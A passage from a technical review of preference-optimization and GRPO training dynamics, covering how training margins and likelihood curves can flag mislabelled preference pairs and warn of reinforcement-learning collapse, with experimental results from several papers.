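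A gap between training and held-out margins suggests that the model has learned something about its training pairs that does not fully carry over to new ones, but only if the comparison is fair. The developer should split the data at random, keep all pairs with the same prompt in the same set, and score both sets at the same checkpoint. Otherwise, the gap may come from longer responses in one set, or from training margins that the software logged at earlier steps.

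The gap between the training and held-out margins can widen without the model becoming worse on new pairs. For example, if the training margin rises from 2 to 6 while the held-out margin rises from 1 to 1.5, the gap grows from 1 to 4.5. Only the held-out curves can show whether the model has become worse, and a fall in held-out accuracy is more worrying than a rise in held-out loss alone.

The gap is also an unreliable signal to stop training. Olmo3-7B gave its best answers after memorising nearly all its demonstrations, while the Pythia models' answers got worse during their first pass through the data, when there should have been almost no gap. If the margins separate, a developer has good reason to sample answers from checkpoints before and after that point, but should sample them at intervals even if the margins do not separate.

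## Can the curves identify mislabelled or unsuitable pairs?

The idea of finding bad training examples by watching how a model learns them comes from classification, where each example has one label from a fixed list. A classifier usually trains on the same examples for many epochs, so the software can record how well the model fits each one in every epoch. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", the other cat photographs push the model towards "cat", and it fits the wrong label late or never.

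Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, records the probability the model gives to an example's assigned label in each epoch. It plots the mean of these probabilities against their standard deviation. Examples with a low mean and a low standard deviation are hard to learn, and labelling errors often collect among them. Toneva and colleagues had earlier counted forgetting events, the times an example goes from correctly to wrongly classified. An example that the model never gets right has no forgetting events, so it needs separate treatment. Pleiss and colleagues (2020) used the area under the margin. With T epochs, y for the assigned label and z for the raw scores, it is

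$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k\neq y} z_k^{(t)}\Big]$$

A negative value means that some other label usually had a higher score than the assigned one.

### From labels to pairs of texts

The DPO margin is the natural counterpart for preference pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses its sign without changing its size, so a model that has learned the general preference from other pairs should give a flipped pair a negative margin. The average margin over several checkpoints corresponds to the area under the margin.

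These statistics need several readings of each pair, and a one-epoch training log has only one. That reading is taken before memorisation can affect it, but it still depends on when the pair comes up in training. Margins start at zero, so a pair that comes up early looks harder than it would at the end. Rescoring the pairs at later checkpoints removes the effect of timing, but by then the model has trained on some of them.

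The label also means something different. A photograph shows a cat or it does not, whereas two long answers can differ in accuracy, tone, length and completeness, and reasonable people may disagree about which is better. A persistently high loss or negative margin therefore has several possible causes:

| Cause | Effect on the pair's numbers | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | the margin goes negative as other pairs teach the general preference | new raters who do not see the old label |
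| Near tie | the margin stays small and may change sign between runs | several raters, or another seed |
| Pair too hard for the model | the margin stays near or below zero | scores from a larger model |
| Unusual length | many small changes add up to a large margin of either sign | the margin per token |
| Reference model strongly favours the rejected response | the raw gap stays negative even if the margin is positive | the stored reference log-probabilities |

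The last cause matters most for losses without a reference model, such as SimPO's, because a large initial deficit then keeps the loss high. Several causes can also apply to the same pair.

A separate reward model is not enough on its own to identify mislabelled or unsuitable pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used one to score both responses in every pair of five open preference datasets. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easier to spot. The remaining 20–30% in the other four are not all labelling errors, since reward models also make mistakes and some pairs contain nearly identical answers.

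### Scoring pairs with models that never trained on them

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Selective DPO, the most thorough attempt to rank preference pairs by their training behaviour. They first defined a pair's learned step as the step after which its margin stays above 0.4. They then followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 runs, using four models and ten training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so the order depended little on the seed or the training sample.

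Finding the learned step means rescoring the pairs after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a validation loss:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Compute the DPO loss of every pair under the model trained on the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the pair's three losses.

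Scoring each pair with finished models that did not train on it deals with both timing and memorisation. The average validation loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 for the four models. This method requires training six extra models, each on half the data, which amounts to three full epochs of training before the final run starts.

Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla's DPO mix, a smaller and cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They compared random order, sorting the pairs from easy to difficult, and random order using only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs. A reward model compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Including the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit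 came from leaving the difficult pairs out.

#### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained the damage by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and training Mistral-7B again. The performance drop remained, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

The result of that test is evidence against the view that most difficult pairs are mislabelled, but a substantial minority could still be. If a quarter of the hardest pairs had wrong labels, reversing all of them would correct 10% of the dataset and corrupt another 30%.

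The pairs suggest such a mixture. In the easiest examples, the chosen response is a plain answer and the rejected one is full of stage directions such as giggling and bouncing. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels look correct but the tasks are hard, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the highest-loss examples, one prompt asks only for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The chosen response adds the punctuation and a long travel description, while the rejected response only punctuates the line. Gao and colleagues judge two of the three highest-loss examples to be mislabelled. The model had learned from other pairs to prefer plain answers to exuberant ones, so these reversed pairs received a high loss. Three examples at each level are too few to estimate an error rate.

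The effect of model size is better evidence that some pairs are correct but too hard. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult, and the win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. A flipped label is wrong for a model of any size, so labelling errors alone would not obviously move the peak. However, larger models might be less affected by errors, and each peak comes from a parabola fitted to noisy results from ten runs. A 7B model also benefited less from a 3B model's ranking than from its own, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the model.

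Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and lower reward-model scores for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. But both distributions overlapped heavily across difficulty levels, so neither length nor reward-model score could replace the validation loss.

#### Gains in conversation, losses in arithmetic

For the final comparison, Gao and colleagues trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests.

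| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 48.8% |

The conversational gains are large, but the comparison with plain DPO gives the filter an advantage. The win rates for plain DPO come from *SimPO*, while Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for their own method. They also chose to keep half the data after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Selective DPO also produces longer answers, which explains why its raw gains exceed the length-controlled ones.

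Mistral-7B lost more than half of its GSM8K score. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the discarded pairs included much of the mathematics and because the model often wrote correct answers in a conversational form that the scoring program rejected. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%, so the pairs between the 50th and 60th percentiles were useful for arithmetic, whatever their effect on conversation.

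### Cheaper filters

Wu and colleagues avoid the extra models by filtering with the margin the model computes anyway. For each batch, their β-DPO method draws 80% of the pairs at random, with a preference for those near the running average M₀. With s for the running standard deviation, a pair with margin M has a sampling weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(M-M_0)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

A pair one standard deviation from the average gets 0.61 times the weight of a pair at the average. This falls to 0.14 at two standard deviations and 0.01 at three. The filter gives the same weight to pairs equally far above or below the average. At the start of training, all margins are close to zero, so the weights can provide little information about the labels.

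The filter alone, without β-DPO's changing beta, raised Pythia-410M's win rate on Anthropic-HH from 26.2% to 29.0% and Pythia-2.8B's from 51.5% to 53.4%. Wu and colleagues also ranked the pairs in each batch by gradient and found that dropping the top 20% worked better than dropping the bottom 20% or 10% from each end. They suggest that the top group is especially prone to flipped labels, based on the improved win rate rather than an inspection of the labels. DPO gives its largest weights to pairs with negative margins, and several of the causes in the table above can produce negative margins.

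#### A map without training curves

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) borrows the layout of dataset cartography but replaces the training record with outside scores. Every response to a prompt is scored with a judge model, a reward model or a measure of similarity to GPT-4o's answer. The mean of the scores measures the quality of the responses, and the variance measures how much they differ. Lee and colleagues set aside the third of the data with the highest variance and split the rest into a high-quality third and a low-quality third.

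Llama-3-8B was trained on each third of UltraFeedback, scored by similarity to GPT-4o's answers, and on a random third as a control. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low quality | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high quality | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All data | 18.2% | 17.5% |

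The selected third clearly beat a random third for this model, although with Mistral-7B and DPO it scored 6.7% against 6.8% for the random third.

The best third contained pairs of similar quality, and the worst contained obvious contrasts. This appears to contradict Selective DPO only because the two methods measure different things. During SimPO training, the model ranked many pairs in the best third wrongly at first, then improved steadily. Selective DPO removes pairs that still have a high loss after the scoring models have learned from other data. An initially wrong ranking is therefore a poor reason to discard a pair.

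#### Checking labels with similarity scores

Lee and colleagues also treated low cosine similarity between their own scores and the dataset's ratings of the responses as a sign of unreliable labels. In one such case, the prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy" and requests a short answer. In UltraFeedback, the correct answer, LaVern Baker, is rated 2.75 and a wrong answer is rated 3.25.

The rating is a real error, but the measure mostly detects how similar the scores are to one another, because cosine similarity depends heavily on this when all the ratings and scores are positive. The four responses had ratings of 3.25, 2.75, 3.0 and 2.5 and scores of 0.22, 1.0, 0.08 and 0.11, giving a similarity of 0.67. Rearranging the ratings to match the order of the scores perfectly would raise it only to 0.74. Four responses with scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 would have a similarity of 0.99 even if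 their ratings were in exactly the reverse order. A correlation that first subtracts the average rating and the average score would avoid this problem.

The training results are mixed too. Lee and colleagues took the 1% of UltraFeedback with the lowest similarity and replaced its ratings with their own scores. This raised the win rate on MT-Bench from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO.

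### Reweighting and correcting pairs during training

Two methods from the summer of 2026 keep every pair but change how much each one influences training. Their experiments also directly test whether mislabelled pairs can be detected, because the researchers flipped some labels themselves and knew which ones.

#### Learned weights

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026), Qu, Li and Yuan proposed a small network that gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, calculated from the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards. To train the network without clean labels, they translate prompts from English to Chinese and back. The network learns weights that keep the language model's confident preferences the same when the prompt is reworded.

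The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 then compared the model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a plain DPO model, with ties allowed.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Mean weight, unflipped pairs | Mean weight, flipped pairs | Wins over DPO | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% | 14.0% |
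| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 61.1% | 8.5% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% | 11.6% |
| Anthropic-HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% | 20.3% |
| Anthropic-HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic-HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% | 16.6% |

The weights separated flipped from unflipped pairs best on TL;DR with 20% noise, but the highest win rate came from Anthropic-HH with 30% noise, where the separation was much weaker. At 40% noise on Anthropic-HH, the network barely distinguished the two groups, but the model still won more than twice as often as it lost.

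Part of the benefit may come from reshaping the loss for every pair. Qu and colleagues tested a fixed weight of σ(m), where m is the margin, in place of the learned one. If the weight is treated as a constant during each update, the gradient on each pair is scaled by σ(m)σ(−m). This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at −2 and 0.02 at −4, whereas plain DPO's factor rises to 0.98 at −4. Training therefore largely stops correcting the model on pairs with strongly negative margins, whether or not their labels are wrong. The fixed weight won 37.5% to 63.9% of comparisons, close to the learned weights in several settings and well below them in others.

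#### Reversing suspicious labels

In August, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, went further and let training reverse a label. After a short warm-up with ordinary DPO, they convert each margin into a z-score, using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. They then divide a total weight of one among three treatments:

- **Clean:** the usual DPO loss, which gains weight as the z-score rises.
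- **Flip:** the DPO loss with the two responses swapped, which gains weight as the z-score falls.
- **Tie:** a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction, which gains relative weight near a z-score of zero.

A pair can look suspicious simply because its margin is below average. Cho and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with "hard-pair corruption", a term they do not define. The method favoured the flip treatment for far more pairs than they had flipped. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

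| Labels flipped | Pairs for which "flip" had the largest weight | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.4% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 35.3% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 44.2% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 49.8% | 0.59 |

At 5% and 10%, the flipped pairs looked less suspicious than the others. This could happen if the hard pairs were ones whose original labels contradicted the model, since flipping those labels would make them agree with it. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, the AUROC was 0.73. These figures support Cho and colleagues' warning against using the weights to audit a dataset.

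Ties are also hard to tell from flips. When Cho and colleagues mixed in pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores, the flip weight detected these ties slightly better (AUROC 0.66) than the tie weight did (0.62).

The trained models did well nevertheless. Cho and colleagues used average win rates over three benchmarks to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a DPO model trained on the same labels. They did this for two datasets, Nectar and an ORPO mixture.

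| Labels flipped | Nectar | ORPO mixture |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 69.5% |

The method made little difference on the original labels and helped more as noise increased, as a correction for noise should. Some of this growing benefit may reflect the decline of the DPO model used for comparison. On UltraFeedback without added noise, removing label flipping lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, so flipping labels contributed more than reducing weights alone.

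The choice of judge may have inflated the results. Cho and colleagues scored most answers with the reward model Skywork, and they report that the flip weights predict where Skywork's preferences differ from UltraFeedback's labels, with an AUROC of 0.78. A model trained towards Skywork's preferences would naturally win more often when Skywork is the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, was 61% instead of 77%.

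### How many flagged pairs are really flipped?

Even a good screen flags many correct pairs when errors are rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and 10% of them have flipped labels. A hypothetical screen flags 80% of the flipped pairs and 15% of the clean ones:

| | Flipped | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,350 | 2,150 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,650 | 7,850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

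Only 37% of the flagged pairs are flipped. What the developer should do with them depends on this share:

- **Removing** all flagged pairs lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.5%, but discards 1,350 correct pairs.
- **Reversing** all flagged labels corrects 800 pairs and corrupts 1,350, which raises the error rate to 15.5%.
- **Reviewing** the flagged pairs by hand finds 800 errors, compared with about 215 in a random sample of the same size.

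Reversing the labels of the flagged pairs reduces the number of errors only when more than half of those pairs are mislabelled. For this screen, that requires an error rate above about 16% in the whole dataset. At an error rate of 5%, 22% of the flagged pairs would be mislabelled, compared with 57% at an error rate of 20%.

The hypothetical screen is also better than the flip weights in PLC-DPO. The screen's rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores of flipped and clean pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread. Under the same assumption, a score with an AUROC of 0.73 would have to flag about 49% of clean pairs to catch 80% of the flipped ones. In the same dataset, only about 15% of the pairs it flagged would be flipped.

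A developer can estimate a screen's detection rate by reversing the labels of a few hundred randomly chosen pairs before training and counting how many the screen flags. Pleiss and colleagues used a related method, giving some examples a made-up label to set the threshold for the area under the margin. Deliberately reversed labels are probably easier to detect than natural errors, because a random sample includes many pairs with an obvious winner, while raters tend to make mistakes on close calls. To learn what share of flagged pairs are real errors, the developer needs people to check a sample of the flagged pairs without seeing the original labels.

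### Does removing the flagged pairs help?

A filter that finds errors may not improve the model, for instance if the remaining pairs already outweigh those errors. Qu and colleagues' results at 40% noise suggest that a filter can also improve the model without finding errors. Removing pairs changes the mix of tasks, the typical length of responses and the number of updates, and any of these changes can alter a win rate. Lee and colleagues' comparison with a random third of the pairs controls for the number of updates, but not for task or length.

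Djuhera and colleagues show how much the mix of tasks matters. They combined the five open datasets and kept pairs with good prompts, highly scored chosen responses and preferences that matched their reward model's ranking. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting 170,000 pairs gave an average benchmark score of 54.2, barely above the 54.0 from Tülu's much larger preference dataset, and lowered the instruction-following score from 80.4 to 79.4. The filter had removed too many information requests and reasoning tasks. They then added back about 20,000 pairs, chosen partly by task and with a looser prompt requirement for some, which raised the average to 56.0 and the instruction-following score to 81.1.

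Methods designed for noisy labels can make a model worse when most labels are correct. Cho and colleagues tested ROPO, an earlier method that combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering. ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons with DPO when 30% of Nectar's labels were flipped, but only 25.9% with the original labels. A developer who doesn't know the error rate should check a sample of labels by hand before choosing such a method, and compare the filtered model with one trained after removing the same number of random pairs, matched for length and task.

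## Do the same signals appear in reinforcement learning?

DPO learns from recorded pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and learns from their scores. Most of the research on likelihoods in this setting concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses, often eight, and a program or a reward model scores them. GRPO then converts each score r_i into an advantage:

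$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in a response shares the response's advantage. The update pushes the token's log-probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. GRPO stops pushing a token further once its probability has moved past a set limit, commonly about 20% from its value at sampling.

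When a program can check the answer, the score is usually 1 or 0. Correct responses then play the part of chosen responses, and incorrect ones the part of rejected responses. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, prove that GRPO with such scores amounts to preference optimization between the two groups. The weights depend on how many responses are correct:

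| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

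### Why a single response is hard to follow

DPO trains on the same pairs in every epoch, but GRPO uses a response for one or a few updates and then discards it. The share of correct responses also changes as the model improves. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) therefore drops the fixed probe responses used for DPO and studies how the tokens in one group of responses affect each other during an update.

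A developer can still score the same correct responses just before and just after an update. This isolates the effect of that update but doesn't show how the likelihoods change over many updates. The alternative is to plot the average log-probability of the correct responses the model sampled at each step. That curve covers the whole run, but each point comes from different text.

A curve based on fresh samples is also closely tied to entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For responses y sampled from the model π itself,

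$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] = -H(\pi)$$

where H is the entropy over whole responses. If the average log-probability of all fresh samples falls by 5, entropy has risen by 5. Looking only at the correct samples loosens this connection without removing it, so a fall in likelihood and a rise in entropy do not count as two independent warnings.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues use the term lazy likelihood displacement for cases where training improves the objective but a correct response's log-probability rises by less than a small constant ε, or falls. With an ε of 0.05, for example, a gain of 0.02 would qualify. In DPO, likelihood displacement refers only to a fall.

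The cutoff for too small a gain is partly a matter of choice, since halving the learning rate roughly halves every gain. Ren suggests comparing a question's gain with the average gain on the other questions. By that standard, some questions would gain too little in almost any run.

To measure the effect, Deng, Ren and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. They tested two Qwen 2.5 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a harder competition. The correct responses lost log-probability on a substantial share of questions with the DeepSeek model and gained only a little on many questions with the Qwen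 models.

They then repeated the updates with the negative advantages set to zero, so the model learned only from correct responses. Gains were much larger overall, and several times larger on many of the questions where GRPO had produced the smallest gains. On some questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less this way than with GRPO, so penalising incorrect responses can also help the correct ones.

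These responses came from the model itself, so off-policy data cannot explain the result. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. One problem asked how many numbers below 30 are both prime and odd. An incorrect response listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised the whole response, including the correct steps it shared with the correct responses.

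### Does a larger gain make a better model?

Training only on correct responses raised their likelihood more than ordinary GRPO did, but produced a slightly worse model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% after GRPO.

Deng, Ren and colleagues therefore kept the incorrect responses but reduced the penalty on selected tokens. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), compares each token in an incorrect response with every token in the correct ones. It multiplies the similarity of each pair's hidden embeddings by the similarity of the model's prediction errors, then sums the products. A high total means penalising the token would limit the rise in the correct responses' likelihood. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens increased the gain on every question, while removing it from the same number of random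 tokens helped only modestly.

The full training runs gave these average accuracies:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

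The gains are all in the same direction but rest on small tests. The 3B model's entire average gain comes from the AMC benchmark, where its score rose by 12.5 points, or five questions at 2.5 points each. Two of its other four scores fell. The accuracy comparison also lacks the random-token control, so a generally weaker penalty might have helped as much.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to treat a small gain as a fault in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. They measured every token's log-probability before and after GRPO updates and found that nearly half moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their response's advantage. The strongest interactions were between occurrences of the same token that the model had predicted with low confidence. If a token appears equally often in correct and incorrect responses, in similar contexts, the updates to its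 probability largely cancel because the advantages sum to zero. The remaining update is concentrated on tokens more typical of correct responses.

To test whether this selection was useful, they sampled continuations of a response with and without a given token. Tokens whose probability GRPO had raised led to correct answers more often than tokens whose probability it had lowered, whether the response they came from was correct or incorrect. Training only on correct responses mainly boosted template and formatting tokens. A correct response's total likelihood can thus rise slowly because GRPO isn't boosting those tokens.

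On this account, NTHR removes some of the penalties that make the selection work. Yet Cheng and colleagues also improved accuracy, by keeping all the responses to a question in the same update and balancing correct and incorrect ones. Average accuracy rose from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary GRPO run had collapsed. Since both approaches helped, developers can't tell from accuracy alone whether they should try to correct small gains.

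### Collapse in search agents

The case for treating likelihood as a warning is stronger for agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Search-R1, a training setup in which a model writes search queries, reads Wikipedia passages and then answers a factual question. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. With ordinary GRPO, the reward in all four runs dropped to zero within 300 steps.

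In the run they describe in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses changed well before the reward did:

| Training step | Likelihood of correct responses | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 60 | almost flat | rising |
| about 60 to 120 | slow, steady fall | still rising |
| after about 120 | sharp fall | begins to decline |

Gradient size stayed stable until about step 120 and then surged. Entropy also rose sharply, but response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer answers do not explain the fall. Deng, Li and colleagues also repeated the single-update test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Between steps 120 and 140, the likelihood of correct responses fell on more than half of the questions tested.

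They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. As the model becomes less confident, its incorrect responses become less probable and produce larger gradients, which further lower the likelihood of similar correct responses. Search makes such similarity common. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of incorrect responses retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct response. In one example, two responses searched for the winner of a 2015 rugby league final in almost the same words. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", so GRPO rewarded one query and penalised the other.

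#### A penalty on falling likelihood

Their regularizer, LLDS, applies to responses with an advantage of zero or more. For each action, such as a search query or a final answer, it does nothing if the action's total log-probability has held steady or risen since sampling. If the total has fallen, LLDS adds a penalty for the tokens that lost log-probability. For example, if three tokens change by +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, the total change is −0.3 and the penalty is based on the 0.6 lost by the last two.

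A weight of 0.01 on this penalty delayed the collapse of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from about step 200 to 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
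| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 21.2% | 37.4% |

For the Qwen models, the GRPO figures are those Search-R1 reported for the best checkpoint before collapse. The gains are therefore measured against a working model, though LLDS also allowed training to continue for longer. A variant that relaxed the penalty on final answers raised Qwen2.5-3B-Base further, to 44.0%. That extra gain was larger than the one from LLDS itself, and the model also began to search more than twice per question instead of once.

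The effect of the weight supports the view that falling likelihood contributes to collapse. But LLDS also limits how far each update can move the model, which might itself stabilise training. A comparison with an equally strong limit on unrelated text would help to separate these two explanations.

### Did likelihood give the first warning?

In the search run, likelihood began to fall about 60 steps before the training reward did, so it gave a useful warning earlier than reward did. The comparison does not establish that likelihood also fell before a decline in accuracy on held-out questions.

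It is also unclear how often the warning would be false. Every ordinary Qwen run in the search study collapsed, so none can show whether likelihood sometimes falls without harm. The mathematics results suggest that stagnation, at least, is a poor reason to stop training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than doubled its accuracy with GRPO, even though many of its questions had shown little gain in the single-update test. A fair test would fix a threshold in advance and apply it to both successful and failed runs.

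Other studies of collapse track entropy instead. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics and question answering. In four combinations of model and dataset, reward collapsed between about step 160 and step 600, and entropy rose sharply at the onset. They then estimated how each token's update would change entropy. Blocking updates that would sharply raise entropy kept all four runs stable. When they also blocked updates that would sharply lower it, the runs collapsed sooner than with no filter. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapsed at about step 250 instead of 500.

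Unlike the LLDS experiment, this one has a control for the effect of making fewer updates. The filter that removed more updates did worse, so making fewer updates cannot alone explain the benefit. However, entropy rose sharply during the collapse, so it gave less warning than the slow fall in likelihood in the search run.

Other runs show the opposite warning sign. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received an extra reward for accurate predictions and ended up solving nothing. Their entropy fell before the collapse, which means their own responses were becoming more likely on average. Falling entropy combined with saturated predictions and a fixed response length gave 15 to 30 steps of warning. Entropy alone gave false alarms, including one run where it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

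A practitioner's guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), treats a steady fall in entropy per token from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of coming collapse. If the two works measure entropy the same way, a developer who followed this rule would have stopped that run just before it improved. The guide also recommends watching the spread of rewards, the KL divergence and the gradient norm, and reports that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks.

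### Preference and safety training

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. A reward model's helpfulness score is less reliable than checking a sum, so a positive advantage may not mean that a response should become more likely.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) applied GRPO to the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, using a reward model for the scores. GRPO reached a reward of 0.236 and the paper's own method, RGPO, reached 0.243, a difference well within the variation between seeds. But GRPO's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.78, compared with 0.36 for RGPO. Two runs can therefore reach nearly the same reward even though one model has drifted much further from its starting point.

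*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared GRPO with DPO trained on recorded pairs. The task was to adjust audio in response to conversational requests. GRPO's outputs always had the required format, even without a KL penalty, while DPO stopped producing it reliably. The paper attributes DPO's failure to the drop in likelihood that its loss permits. However, GRPO's reward also explicitly penalised every formatting error, which gave it another advantage.

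In safety training, a likelihood curve can be flat for a different reason. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that GRPO gets a safety signal only when a group contains both safe and unsafe responses. With groups of eight, a model that answers a prompt safely half the time produces a mixed group 99% of the time. This drops to 57% when the model is safe 90% of the time, and to 8% when it is safe 99% of the time. The likelihood of safe responses may then stop rising because most groups produce no safety signal.

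Tracking the probability of a fixed set of responses could make safety training easier to follow, since the measurement does not depend on what the model happens to sample. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) did this while training models on toxic prompts paired with refusals, rather than with GRPO. The total probability of its predefined refusals reached about 10% on normal prompts in the early and middle phases of training, even though the model might not yet visibly refuse. At that probability, a single sampled answer would usually not be a refusal, but ten samples would include at least one about 65% of the time.

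## How well do the curves predict held-out behaviour?

A likelihood curve describes responses that already exist, while users receive responses that the model writes. Ranking accuracy and win rate show how much this matters. Write D for the distribution of preference pairs, π_θ for the trained model and q for the model that supplies the comparison answers. Then

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\ell_\theta(y_c) \ge \ell_\theta(y_r)\big]$$

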